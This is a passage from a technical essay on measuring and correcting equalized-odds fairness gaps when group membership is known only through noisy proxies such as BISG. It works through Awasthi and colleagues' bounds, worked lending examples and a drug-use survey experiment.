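Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly in both groups, in proportion to their probability of belonging to each. In the first example, this recovers the true 40 points because the decision depends only on the neighborhood. In the second, it gives about 18 points, which is still too high but much closer.

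They tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 with self-reported race, using only the racial make-up of the census tract as the proxy. Thresholding overstated the approval-rate gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in tracts where their group predominated than elsewhere, and the thresholded proxy mostly identified applicants in those tracts. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the overstatement and left 63% of applicants unclassified, up from 6.5%.

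These are gaps in overall approval rates, so they are not direct evidence about equalized odds. Fixing the label would weaken the connection between neighborhood and approval, because people in richer areas are presumably more likely to repay, but it is unlikely to remove the connection entirely.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found a similar pattern in insurance. They linked the self-reported race of North Carolina voters to car insurance prices by ZIP code. The errors of BISG, and of a version that adds first names, varied with the ZIP code's racial make-up and economic conditions, and remained correlated with prices after the usual controls. The estimated racial differences could therefore be too small or too large.

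### Surnames, heights and photographs

Awasthi and colleagues give three examples of proxies that might satisfy their assumption. The most convincing uses height to predict sex while the classifier uses grades to predict aptitude for a job. The people whose sex this proxy gets wrong are mostly tall women and short men, and there is little reason for their grades to differ from those of others with the same sex and aptitude. Childhood health might affect both height and grades, but the effect is probably small.

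Their second example uses surname to predict race and income to predict creditworthiness. They call independence "very plausible" there, but it is less safe to assume than in the height example. Within a broad category such as Asian or Hispanic, surnames often indicate national origin, and incomes differ by national origin. Marriage can also change both a person's surname, putting them in the wrong proxy group, and their household income. Xin and colleagues describe a method by McCartan and colleagues that more cautiously assumes surname is independent of the outcome given race, location and other known characteristics. Surname alone is still more likely to satisfy the independence assumption than BISG, which also uses address. Adding the address makes the proxy more accurate, but it also brings in income differences that make the proxy's errors correlate with the decision.

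The third example is crowdsourcing, where research usually assumes that a worker's chance of error depends on the true answer and not on the particular item. The assumption is reasonable if workers judge sex from a photograph while the classifier uses a credit file. If the classifier uses the same photograph, poor lighting could cause errors by both.

When a company trains its own group predictor, the predictor and the classifier normally share features. In Bharti and colleagues' setting, both models have access to the same features. Two models with the same inputs can still make unrelated errors, but nothing about how they are built ensures this. An unusual applicant is likely to be hard for both models to classify correctly.

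### Which attribute predictor measures gaps best

Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) show in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* that choosing the most accurate group predictor can be a mistake. They trained seven predictors of gender on the UCI Adult dataset, a standard set of census records, and used each to estimate the gap in true positive rates between men and women for a classifier that predicts high income. The true gap was 0.115.

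| Gender predictor | Accuracy | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | 0.124 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.3% | 0.145 |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | 0.205 |
| Neural network | 83.4% | 0.103 |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.7% | 0.120 |

Six of the seven predictors overstated the gap, which cannot happen under conditional independence, so the assumption fails on these data. The least accurate predictor came closest to the true gap.

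Even when the assumption holds, accuracy is the wrong target for a proxy, because the way its errors are split between the groups also affects the measured gap. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues prove that if the groups are equally large among people with the positive label, and the total number of errors is fixed, the best predictor for measuring the gap distributes its errors as unevenly as possible between the groups. In the running example, the proxy misplaces 1,000 of the 5,000 reliable borrowers, 500 from each group. If it instead misplaced 1,000 from group 0 and none from group 1, proxy group 0 would contain only true members, and 1,000 of the 3,500 people in proxy group 1 would not belong there. F would fall from 0.4 to 0.286, and the true gap of 0.1 would look like 0.071 instead of 0.06.

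This result concerns measurement under independence and doesn't justify a lopsided predictor in general. A company that knows its flip rates can correct the measured gap in either case.

They tested that correction on 2,883 English and German soccer players. One model predicted nationality from the player's name, with an error of 25%, and another used age and an overall skill rating to predict whether the player earned more than the median. The true gap between the nationalities averaged 0.14, and the uncorrected measurement was off by 0.083 on average. Correcting it with flip rates and group sizes estimated from 100 players with known nationality and wage reduced the error to 0.054. Measuring the gap directly on those 100 players gave an error of 0.084.

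On the Adult data, the corrected gap was more accurate than direct measurement on a small sample but less accurate than the uncorrected gap. The correction enlarges the measured gap by dividing it by 1 − F, which is the wrong adjustment when the proxy's errors have already inflated the gap.

### Checking the assumption

Awasthi and colleagues measure violations by comparing the two sides of the equation that defines the assumption. For each label and true group, they take the joint probability of a prediction and a proxy value, subtract the product of the two separate probabilities, and ignore the sign. The largest difference over all combinations is the measure:

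max | Pr[Ỹ = ỹ, A_c = a′ | Y = y, A = a] − Pr[Ỹ = ỹ | Y = y, A = a] · Pr[A_c = a′ | Y = y, A = a] |.

When computed from exact probabilities, this quantity is zero if and only if the assumption holds. It was 0.017 for the soccer players. In survey data on drug use, where gender is the group and two personality traits are used to predict it, Awasthi and colleagues report values of 0.032 to 0.036 for three drugs and take them as a sign that the assumption might nearly hold.

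Small values of the measure are hard to interpret. Among the reliable borrowers in group 0, the classifier refuses 10% and the proxy puts 20% in the wrong group. Even if the proxy misplaced everyone who was refused, the measure would be only 0.08. A value of 0.033 would mean that the proxy misplaced 53% of the refused and 16% of the approved, which is a large difference for a lender trying to find out whom it wrongly refuses. The measure is only 0.034 in Awasthi and colleagues' counterexample, where the correction widens a gap.

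Sampling error, by contrast, inflates the measure. The measure is a maximum of absolute differences, so it is almost always above zero in a finite sample, even when independence holds exactly. Awasthi and colleagues computed it on a third of the drug survey's 1,885 records, split by label and gender. In a sample that small, chance alone would produce a value of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. The reported figures are therefore about as consistent with exact independence as with a violation large enough to matter.

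Ghazimatin and colleagues instead used a statistical test, on the soccer data and on a set of authors whose gender a model guessed from their first names. The test did not reject independence at the 5% level in any run. It was lenient, however, because they counted a rejection only if the tests for both true groups rejected independence.

Either check needs records that contain the label, true group, proxy and prediction for the same people. As Bharti and colleagues point out, a developer who lacks the label and true group for the same people cannot test the assumption. A lender could ask a sample of applicants to volunteer their race, as Regulation B allows for self-testing, though those who answer may differ from those who don't.

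Some recent papers avoid the assumption or document its failure. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) finds every joint distribution that fits a set of separate datasets, and so gives a range for the gap instead of a single figure. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) constructs cases in which a predictor is fair between people's most probable groups but unfair between their true groups. Bharti and colleagues replace independence with a condition on the rates and errors that a developer can compute from its two datasets.

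## Fitting the correction with a proxy and applying it with the true attribute

Suppose the proxy's errors satisfy conditional independence, and a lender fits the correction on past records that contain the proxy but not the true group, then applies it to new applicants whose true group it knows. The correction usually leaves some of the gap between the true groups, but Awasthi and colleagues prove a limit on how much.

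### Poor records, known applicants

In Awasthi and colleagues' noise model, the lender keeps the linear program but replaces A with A_c in every coefficient. For example, H(y, a) becomes the approval rate among people with label y whom the proxy puts in group a. Solving the program still gives four probabilities, p(ỹ, a). For each new applicant, the lender looks up the probability for the given classifier's decision and the applicant's true group.

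This setup suits an organization that lacks the true attribute in its old data but can collect it for new cases. For example, a hospital might fit the correction on archived X-rays that don't record the patients' sex, using a model's guess instead, and then ask each new patient. Doctors already use sex in a similar way when they read some blood tests against different normal ranges for men and women.

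This approach is poorly suited to consumer lending, at least in the United States. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, note that some applications can't use the group for every decision, for practical or legal reasons. Even where the law permits it, a regulator may hold the race data. The regulator could help fit the correction once through an encrypted computation, but probably couldn't take part every time someone applies for a loan. In hiring, Awasthi and colleagues' own example, the correction conflicts with the U.S. Code's ban on altering test results by race or sex.

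Randomized response doesn't fit this setting well either, because people who would only give a randomized answer for a dataset are unlikely to want to state their true group on an application form. Mozannar and colleagues remark that having the true attribute at decision time makes the problem considerably simpler, because the final decision then does not depend on the noisy report. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, note the same restriction and design a training method that also tolerates noise in future people's group labels.

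An organization that knows the true group of every new person also has little reason to rely on the proxy beyond the first few years. As loans run their course, a lender accumulates records with both the label and the true group, and it can eventually refit the correction on those. These records will be incomplete, because the lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.

### The bound

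Awasthi and colleagues' first theorem assumes conditional independence and that no flip rate equals 1. Then, for each label,

new true gap ≤ F · old true gap,

where F is the contamination factor for that label. Each label has its own F, so the limit on the true positive gap can differ from the limit on the false positive gap.

The result follows from a short subtraction. Fix a label y and let D = H(y, 0) − H(y, 1), the true gap with its sign. Let R₀ and R₁ be the given classifier's rates in the two proxy groups. Each is a weighted average of the true rates, with contaminated shares c₀ and c₁, so

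R₀ = H(y, 0) − c₀D

R₁ = H(y, 1) + c₁D.

Now write d₀ = p(1, 0) − p(0, 0), which is how much an approval by the given classifier raises the final chance of a loan for someone in group 0, and define d₁ in the same way for group 1. A set of people whom the given classifier approves at rate r ends up, under group 0's treatment, with the rate p(0, 0) + d₀r. The program requires the two proxy groups to end up equal:

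p(0, 0) + d₀R₀ = p(0, 1) + d₁R₁.

The lender, however, applies these probabilities to the true groups, whose original rates are R₀ + c₀D and R₁ − c₁D. Their new rates are

group 0: p(0, 0) + d₀R₀ + d₀c₀D

group 1: p(0, 1) + d₁R₁ − d₁c₁D.

By the constraint, the first two terms in each line add up to the same number. Subtracting one line from the other leaves (d₀c₀ + d₁c₁) · D, so

new true gap = |d₀c₀ + d₁c₁| · old true gap.

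All four probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so d₀ and d₁ lie between −1 and 1. The multiplier is therefore at most c₀ + c₁, which equals F.

Awasthi and colleagues reach the same expression by a longer route. They rewrite the gap in terms of the program's objective and say the main difficulty is tracking how the optimal probabilities change under noise. But the last line of their proof before the final inequality matches the formula above term by term, and the subtraction never uses the fact that the probabilities are optimal. The bound therefore holds for any probabilities that equalize the proxy groups' rates, whatever losses the lender assigns to its mistakes and however it breaks ties between equally good solutions.

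### When the bound is below one

With γ₀ and γ₁ the two groups' flip rates for the label, and p the share of people with that label who belong to group 1, a little algebra gives

1 − F = p(1 − p)(1 − γ₀ − γ₁) / (m₀m₁),

where m₀ and m₁ are the shares of people with that label whom the proxy puts in group 0 and in group 1. Everything on the right except 1 − γ₀ − γ₁ is positive. F is therefore below 1 exactly when the two flip rates add up to less than 1, and in that case the correction strictly narrows any gap that exists.

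The sum is exactly 1 when the proxy is as likely to put a member of group 1 in group 0 as it is a member of group 0. Such a proxy tells the lender nothing about the group. Any sum below 1 means that the proxy leans the right way, however slightly. (The separate requirement that each flip rate be below 1 ensures that neither proxy group is empty.)

The proxy's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the correction narrows the gap. Suppose that 90% of the people with a given label belong to group 0, and that the proxy misclassifies 85% of them and 5% of those in group 1. It is wrong about 77% of people with that label, but the flip rates sum to 0.9, so the correction still narrows the gap. The guaranteed improvement is small because F is about 0.93.

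### The running example

With the proxy groups' rates from the lender's file, the program's two constraints are now

0.88 · p(1, 0) + 0.12 · p(0, 0) = 0.82 · p(1, 1) + 0.18 · p(0, 1)

0.34 · p(1, 0) + 0.66 · p(0, 0) = 0.16 · p(1, 1) + 0.84 · p(0, 1).

The optimum is again where the upper edges of the two regions cross, at a false positive rate of 0.331 and a true positive rate of 0.857. To reach it, the lender keeps a yes in group 0 with probability 0.973 and never changes a no. In group 1, it keeps every yes and changes a no to a yes with probability 0.204. Based on its file, the lender expects both groups to reach that point, but neither does.

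| True group and label | Approved before | After, fitted with the true group | After, fitted with the proxy | Rate, fitted with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, would repay | 2,250 | 2,158 | 2,190 | 0.876 |
| Group 0, would default | 1,000 | 959 | 973 | 0.389 |
| Group 1, would repay | 2,000 | 2,158 | 2,102 | 0.841 |
| Group 1, would default | 250 | 959 | 708 | 0.283 |

The true positive gap falls from 0.100 to 0.035 and the false positive gap from 0.300 to 0.106. Both are below the theorem's limits of 0.04 and 0.12 for F = 0.4, because the multiplier in the exact formula is smaller than F. Here d₀ is 0.973, d₁ is 1 − 0.204 = 0.796, and both contaminated shares are 0.2, so the multiplier is 0.2 × (0.973 + 0.796) = 0.354.

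Because the noise makes the classifier look fairer than it is, the program does only enough to close the gaps measured with the proxy, which are smaller than the true ones. All its changes go in the right direction, but it makes too few, changing 646 decisions on average where the fully informed correction changes 1,000. It reverses 20.4% of refusals in group 1 instead of 31.5%, and withdraws 2.7% of approvals in group 0 instead of 4.1%.

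The correction doesn't overshoot in this example because d₀ and d₁ are both positive. The remaining gap has the same sign as the original one, so group 0 is still favored. More generally, the correction doesn't overshoot if, in each group, the corrected classifier is at least as likely to output yes when the given classifier outputs yes as when it outputs no.

### What the lender can promise without knowing F

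Under conditional independence, with flip rates that sum to at most 1, the measured gap is (1 − F) times the true gap, and the correction shrinks the true gap by at least that amount. In the running example, the true positive gap in the lender's file is 0.06, and the correction shrinks the true gap by 0.065.

This promise is useful because the lender can make it without estimating the proxy's errors, but it doesn't bound the gap that remains after the correction. A measured gap of 0.06 could come from a true gap of 0.06 and a perfect proxy, or from a much larger gap and a very poor proxy. To bound the remaining gap, the lender needs to know F, since that gap is at most F / (1 − F) times the measured one. If F is 0.4, a measured gap of 0.06 leaves a gap of at most 0.04. If the flip rate is 0.2 and one group makes up a tenth of the people, F is 0.72, and the remaining gap could be more than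 two and a half times the measured one.

A lender that knows its flip rates could undo the shrinkage first, put the recovered rates into the program, and close the gap completely, apart from sampling error. Awasthi and colleagues analyzed the unmodified method because, they argue, practitioners often have no estimate of the flip rates but may know enough about their field to judge whether the assumptions hold. I think they are right about the flip rates. I am less sure that practitioners can judge conditional independence by intuition, given how often that assumption fails for addresses.

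More records do not help the unmodified method, because F depends on the proxy and not on the number of records. They do help when the noise is added to totals instead of individual labels. In one of Jagielski and colleagues' algorithms, a party that holds the true groups, such as a regulator, protects individuals' privacy by adding random noise to the shares that go into the linear program, and then solves it. The resulting unfairness shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of records. This is much better for fairness than randomizing each person's answer, but everyone has to trust the party that holds the true groups.

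### Beyond two groups and yes-or-no predictions

Awasthi and colleagues expected their results to extend to more than two groups and to equal opportunity, but they left the proofs for later. The subtraction above is enough to establish the bound on the gap.

Equal opportunity keeps the constraint for reliable borrowers and drops the one for defaulters. The bound is proved separately for each label, so it still holds for the true positive gap but no longer for the false positive gap. In the running example, the lender would keep a yes in group 0 with probability 0.82 / 0.88 = 0.932 and change nothing else. This reduces the true positive gap to 0.039, just under the limit of 0.04.

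A lender may also let the proxy groups' rates differ by up to some tolerance, s, to save accuracy. The true gap is then at most s plus F times the old gap. In the running example, a lender that tolerates 0.02 on its file could be left with a gap in true positive rates of up to 0.06.

With several groups, let c_g be the share of proxy group g that truly belongs to other groups. The proxy group's rate then differs from group g's true rate by at most c_g times the largest gap between any two groups' true rates. After the correction, the gap between two groups is at most the sum of their shares times the original largest gap, so the largest gap shrinks if every two shares add up to less than 1. Smaller gaps can grow, and two groups with equal rates before the correction can have slightly different rates after it if the proxy mixes members of other groups into one but not the other.

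When the lender corrects a score with separate thresholds for each group, Awasthi and colleagues note, the optimization is no longer a linear program, and they could not see how to extend their analysis. The subtraction doesn't need the linear program, but it gives a weaker result for scores. Each group's thresholds have their own gap, which is the gap that would appear if the lender used them for everybody. The remaining true gap is at most c₀ times the gap for group 0's thresholds plus c₁ times the gap for group 1's, and so at most F times the score's largest gap at any single threshold. That bound may exceed the gap at the lender's old threshold, so the correction could make a score less fair if its gap was small there and large elsewhere. The independence assumption also has to hold for the whole score, which is more demanding than for a single yes-or-no prediction.

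### How the remaining gap grows with noise

Awasthi and colleagues computed the corrected classifier's true gap over the whole range of flip rates. They chose the group sizes and the classifier's rates, assumed conditional independence, and solved the program exactly at each noise level, without sampling. The main paper shows four settings and the appendix 20 more. In some settings, the flip rate for one group and label grows two, four or eight times as fast as the other three. In others, the rates for the negative label grow twice as fast as those for the positive label, up to 0.8.

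In all four main settings, the true positive gap rises with the noise but stays below the original gap as long as the flip rates for reliable borrowers sum to less than 1. The theorem guarantees that the gap stays below the original under this condition, so the curves are not independent evidence for it. They do show that the bound is quite tight in most cases.

By the formula, the bound is exact when d₀ and d₁ are both 1, meaning that the correction changes no decisions, and nearly exact when it changes few. The bound is loose when the correction changes many decisions, and useless when the program approves or refuses everyone. In that case d₀ and d₁ are both 0 and the true gap is zero at any noise level, so a zero gap doesn't show that the correction worked.

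One of the settings has the same approval rates as the running example but different group sizes. Awasthi and colleagues put 10% of people in the cell of reliable members of group 0, 40% in reliable members of group 1, 20% in defaulters of group 0 and 30% in defaulters of group 1. In a population of 10,000, a flip rate of 0.2 puts 800 true members of group 0 and 800 members of group 1 in the proxy's list of reliable borrowers in group 0, so half of that list is wrong. F for reliable borrowers is 0.56, and solving the program leaves a true positive gap of 0.054, compared with 0.035 when all four cells are equal. With the same proxy accuracy, the correction therefore removes about 46% of the gap in this population and 65% in the one with equal cells.

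For the running example itself, with equal cells, the results are as follows. The theorem's limits are F times 0.1 and F times 0.3.

| Flip rate | F | True positive gap after correction | False positive gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.017 | 0.051 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.035 | 0.106 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.055 | 0.166 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.077 | 0.230 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
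| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.115 | 0.345 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.142 | 0.425 |

With no noise, the correction closes both gaps. At a flip rate of 0.5 the proxy is random, so both proxy groups have the same rates, the classifier looks fair, and the program returns it unchanged. At flip rates in between, the result is a compromise between the fully corrected classifier and the original one. Awasthi and colleagues give this as the intuition for the theorem, but note that if the classifier is very bad, the program might reverse decisions just to gain accuracy.

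Experiments that flipped group labels at random in two real datasets, records from the criminal risk tool COMPAS and census data on income, produced similar curves. Random flipping satisfies the independence assumption by construction, so these experiments show that the result holds with real approval rates and finite samples. They don't test whether real proxies satisfy the assumption.

Awasthi and colleagues also tested repeated use of the correction by reproducing a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, in which users leave a service that classifies them badly. The group that gets worse predictions shrinks, so the next classifier has less data about that group and predicts even worse for it. Applying the correction at every step kept the smaller group from collapsing, even with flip rates of 0.45 in both groups, or 0.1 in one and 0.8 in the other. Both pairs sum to 0.9, just inside the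 theorem's condition. When the groups are equal in size, F is 0.9 for the first pair and 0.8 for the second, so the theorem guarantees little at any single step. My guess is that a small improvement at every step is enough to prevent the decline from starting. Hashimoto and colleagues' own method did slightly better without any group information, though it has no guarantee for each step.

### When the proxy points the wrong way

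In the last two rows of the table, the correction widens the gap. At a flip rate of 0.8, the measured gap has the wrong sign, so the program treats group 1 as the favored group, withdrawing 2.7% of its approvals and reversing 20.4% of refusals in group 0. When the lender applies this correction to the true groups, it takes loans from the group that was already behind and gives more to the group that was ahead. A reliable borrower now has a 78% chance of a loan in group 1 and a 92% chance in group 0.

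A clerical mistake can easily produce a proxy like this, although no one would choose one on purpose and randomized response excludes it. If a data vendor codes women as 1 and the lender codes them as 0, an otherwise excellent proxy has flip rates close to 1. The condition also applies to each label separately, so a proxy can be positively correlated with the true attribute among reliable borrowers and negatively correlated with it among defaulters. In that case the correction narrows one gap and may widen the other.

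The lender knows the true group of each new applicant, so if it can also compute the proxy for them, as it can with a surname model, it can compare the two within a few weeks. That would catch swapped group codes long before anyone has repaid or defaulted. Estimating flip rates for each outcome label takes longer because the lender has to wait for the outcomes. If the lender bought the proxy labels once for an old file and can't produce them for new people, it can't make the comparison and has to rely on the vendor's documentation.

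## Accuracy under a noisy proxy, and a test on survey data

A lender that fits the correction with a proxy usually makes fewer mistakes than one that fits it with the true attribute. In the running example, the given classifier has an error rate of 0.200. Fitting the correction with the true attribute raises this to 0.260, while fitting it with the proxy raises it to 0.239, which is 214 fewer mistakes per 10,000 decisions. The correction fitted with the proxy makes fewer mistakes because it changes fewer decisions, and each change lowers accuracy on average.

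### What the lender pays at each noise level

The extra error shrinks as the proxy gets noisier. With a perfect proxy, it is the full increase in error that equalized odds requires, and with a random proxy it is zero. The errors for the running example are as follows.

| Flip rate | Error after correction | Share of each true gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.260 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.250 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 0.239 | 65% |
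| 0.3 | 0.227 | 45% |
| 0.4 | 0.214 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0% |

At a flip rate of 0.2, the lender removes 65% of each gap and incurs 65% of the extra error that the full correction would add. The two percentages match in every other row too, because the classifier fitted with the proxy is an exact mixture of the full correction and the given classifier. At a flip rate of 0.2, it is equivalent to applying the full correction to each applicant with probability 0.646 and the given classifier with probability 0.354, so its error is the same mixture of their errors, 0.260 and 0.200.

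At a flip rate of 0.2, the correction that the proxy produces leaves gaps of 0.035 and 0.106. If a lender with perfect group data decided to tolerate gaps of that size, the most accurate correction it could find would be the same one. Noise therefore works like a tolerance, except that the lender neither chooses its size nor knows it.

A low error also doesn't show that the correction worked. At a flip rate of 0.8, the correction widens both gaps, yet the error is 0.230, lower than at a flip rate of 0.2. A lender that compared these two proxies only on accuracy would choose the one with the 0.8 flip rate.

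### A theorem for four equal cells

Awasthi and colleagues prove that noise never raises the error of the corrected classifier, but only in a special case. Their second theorem requires that:

- each of the four combinations of label and true group holds a quarter of the people;
- the proxy's errors satisfy conditional independence;
- the flip rate is the same in all four combinations, above 0 and at most 1/2;
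- in each group, the given classifier says yes to a larger share of people with the positive label than of people with the negative label.

Then the correction fitted with the proxy has an error no larger than that of the correction fitted with the true attribute. The two errors are equal only if the given classifier already had no gap.

The running example meets all four conditions, and it is a good place to see how the proof works. Let t₀ = H(1, 0) − H(0, 0), the given classifier's true positive rate in group 0 minus its false positive rate there, and define t₁ in the same way for group 1. In the example these are 0.5 and 0.7. As before, d₀ and d₁ are the amounts by which a yes from the given classifier raises the final chance of a yes in each group. With four equal cells, the error of any corrected classifier is

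error = 1/2 − (d₀t₀ + d₁t₁) / 4.

Since t₀ and t₁ are positive, the error is smallest when d₀ and d₁ are both 1, which means no decisions are changed. Any correction that changes decisions therefore adds mistakes, and the proof has to show that noise keeps d₀ and d₁ closer to 1.

Number the groups so that group 0 has more wrong approvals for each right one, as in the example. Awasthi and colleagues show that the program then has an optimal solution in which a no in group 0 never changes, and in which a yes never changes in at least one of the two groups. Which group that is depends on the sign of

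t₀ − t₁ + H(0, 0) · H(1, 1) − H(1, 0) · H(0, 1).

This expression does not contain the flip rate, so noise cannot move the solution from one case to the other.

If the expression is negative, the classifier is so much better for group 1 that the program can leave group 0 alone and degrade group 1 to match it. Then d₀ is 1 at every noise level. With the true attribute d₁ is t₀/t₁, and with the proxy it is

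d₁ = [(1 − γ)t₀ + γt₁] / [(1 − γ)t₁ + γt₀],

which is closer to 1. The running example would fall under this case if the classifier approved 90% of the reliable borrowers in group 1 instead of 80%. The errors would be 0.175 for the given classifier, 0.250 for the full correction and 0.224 for the correction fitted with a proxy that is wrong 20% of the time.

If the expression is zero or positive, the program leaves every approval in group 1 unchanged and meets the constraints by withdrawing some approvals in group 0 and reversing some refusals in group 1. The running example narrowly falls in this case, since the expression equals 0.03. Awasthi and colleagues prove the inequality by writing out the difference between the two errors and bounding it.

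The mixture gives a shorter argument that covers both cases. In each case, two of the four probabilities stay at 0 or 1 whatever the flip rate, and they have the same values in the given classifier. The sizes of the remaining gaps then determine the other two, and the only solution is the mixture of the full correction and the given classifier. As the flip rate rises toward 1/2, the given classifier's share of the mixture grows, and the error falls toward the lowest value that any correction can reach.

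### The conjecture that failed

Awasthi and colleagues at first conjectured that the result holds without equal cells or a single flip rate, requiring only conditional independence, flip rates that sum to at most 1 for each label, and a classifier better than chance in each group. In the final version of their paper, they refute this conjecture with simulations in which all three conditions hold and the error still rises.

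In the counterexample from the main text, the error rises from 0.400 with the true attribute to 0.407 with a proxy that is wrong 5% of the time. In group 0, the classifier approves 90% of reliable borrowers and no defaulters. In group 1, it approves 50% of reliable borrowers and 40% of defaulters, which is barely better than chance. The following population shares reproduce both error figures, so this section uses them as an illustration: 30% of people are reliable members of group 0, 40% are defaulters in group 0, 10% are reliable members of group 1, and 20% are defaulters in group 1.

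With the true attribute, the program can equalize the rates only by lowering group 0's accuracy to the poor level of group 1's. That would give an error of 0.44, while refusing everyone gives 0.40, so the best fair classifier refuses everyone.

If the proxy puts 5% of people in the wrong group, proxy group 1 contains some members of group 0, whom the classifier judges very well. Group 1's rates therefore look better than they are, at 0.555 for reliable borrowers and 0.362 for defaulters. Based on these rates, the estimated error from keeping group 1's decisions and degrading group 0's to match is 0.395, lower than the error from refusing everyone. The lender chooses this option, but its true error is 0.407.

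The mixture argument breaks down here because the program switches from one kind of solution to another at a flip rate between 4% and 5%. With these shares, the error rises only over a short range of flip rates, and by 10% it is already down to 0.377. The rise is also hard to count as a loss, because the lender with the proxy approves 44% of applicants, while the fully informed lender approves nobody. The lender with the proxy still cuts the gaps from 0.4 each to 0.056 and 0.040.

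The rule also fails in 4 of the 20 settings in the appendix, where Awasthi and colleagues compare the error at a flip rate of 5% with the error at zero. They describe their choice of settings as rather unsystematic and left out those in which noise made no difference, so 4 in 20 is not an estimate of how often the rule fails in practice. In all four, the classifier approves one group more often than the other among both reliable borrowers and defaulters. The same is true of the running example and of several settings where the rule holds, so this pattern doesn't predict failure.

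The mixture gives a partial answer. If the proxy groups contain the same shares of misplaced people for both labels, and the program's solution doesn't jump, then noise lowers the error relative to the full correction whenever the full correction would have raised it. If the full correction would have lowered the error, because the given classifier was worse than a cruder rule, noise removes part of that improvement.

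Later papers do not seem to have settled the general question. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) cites the result on gaps, but it is about training a new model under fairness constraints, where the trade-off between error and noise is different. *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) comes closer. It compares the accuracy and fairness of 14 classifiers on four datasets as noise is added to the sex attribute. Two of the 14 work by post-processing, but neither is Hardt and colleagues' correction. The paper also measures unfairness by averaging the signed differences in true and false positive rates, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out.

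### Drug use and personality

The experiment closest to a real use of a proxy uses data from a survey of 1,885 people, which recorded their demographic details, their scores for seven personality traits, and when they last used each of 19 drugs. Awasthi and colleagues took gender as the sensitive attribute. For each drug, the label was whether the person had used it in the last ten years. They excluded alcohol, caffeine and chocolate, which almost everyone had used, and a fictitious drug that almost nobody claimed to have used, leaving 15.

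They split the people at random into three equal batches. They used the first to train a logistic regression to guess gender from neuroticism and agreeableness, and a small neural network to predict drug use from the other five traits and the demographic details except gender. They fit the correction on the second batch, once with the guessed gender and once with the true one. They then applied both corrections to the third batch, using each person's true gender, and measured gaps and errors. They repeated this for 200 random splits and averaged the results.

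The guessed gender was wrong for about 40% of both men and women. If users and non-users each included equal numbers of men and women, the contamination factor would be 0.8, so 80% of each gap could remain under the theorem on gaps.

| Drug | Share who used it | True positive gap, given → corrected with proxy | False positive gap, given → corrected with proxy | Error, given | Error, corrected with proxy | Error, corrected with true gender |
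|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis | 0.67 | 0.092 → 0.091 | 0.052 → 0.073 | 0.214 | 0.227 | 0.255 |
| Nicotine | 0.67 | 0.081 → 0.041 | 0.077 → 0.047 | 0.317 | 0.329 | 0.332 |
| Benzodiazepines | 0.41 | 0.074 → 0.064 | 0.132 → 0.100 | 0.351 | 0.369 | 0.390 |
| Ecstasy | 0.40 | 0.095 → 0.109 | 0.117 → 0.084 | 0.294 | 0.313 | 0.331 |
| Legal highs | 0.40 | 0.098 → 0.119 | 0.062 → 0.047 | 0.261 | 0.281 | 0.289 |
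| Mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.084 → 0.094 | 0.106 → 0.075 | 0.279 | 0.297 | 0.316 |
| Amphetamines | 0.36 | 0.085 → 0.076 | 0.106 → 0.065 | 0.317 | 0.339 | 0.352 |
| Cocaine | 0.36 | 0.075 → 0.054 | 0.107 → 0.068 | 0.331 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| LSD | 0.29 | 0.076 → 0.095 | 0.082 → 0.059 | 0.246 | 0.264 | 0.279 |
| Methadone | 0.22 | 0.070 → 0.015 | 0.063 → 0.009 | 0.229 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Amyl nitrite | 0.19 | 0.080 → 0.002 | 0.032 → 0.001 | 0.226 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
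| Ketamine | 0.19 | 0.067 → 0.000 | 0.043 → 0.000 | 0.236 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Volatile substances | 0.12 | 0.074 → 0.000 | 0.037 → 0.000 | 0.148 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Heroin | 0.11 | 0.086 → 0.002 | 0.022 → 0.000 | 0.137 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Crack | 0.10 | 0.075 → 0.000 | 0.025 → 0.000 | 0.129 | 0.101 | 0.101 |

Of the 30 gaps, 25 shrank. The true positive gap grew for ecstasy, legal highs, LSD and mushrooms, and the false positive gap grew for cannabis. For every drug, fitting the correction with guessed gender gave an error no larger than fitting it with true gender, as the failed conjecture would imply.

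### A classifier that says no to everyone

For the five drugs at the bottom of the table, both gaps nearly vanish, and the error after correction equals the share of people who used the drug. A classifier that predicts non-use for everyone would give the same result, since it has no gaps and is wrong about every user and nobody else. So the corrected classifiers for these drugs must have predicted non-use for nearly everyone in nearly every split. The corrected classifiers for methadone came close to this. These are inferences from the averages in the tables, which do not include the fitted probabilities.

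*Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021) warns that exact equalized odds on a finite dataset may force a constant prediction. It proposes minimizing unfairness while limiting how far the correction may alter the classifier's output. For the rare drugs, though, the fairness constraint may have contributed little to the constant prediction. The given classifier's error was already higher than the share of users, so most of the people it flagged had not used the drug. A program that minimizes error will change those positive predictions to negative with or without a fairness constraint.

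We can therefore learn little about proxies from these drugs. The correction with true gender collapsed in the same way, and any proxy would probably have done as well. Someone using the classifier to offer help to heroin users would find none of them, whatever the fairness measures showed. Without the five drugs and methadone, 13 of 18 gaps shrank, a much weaker result than 25 of 30.

### Chance in the other nine drugs

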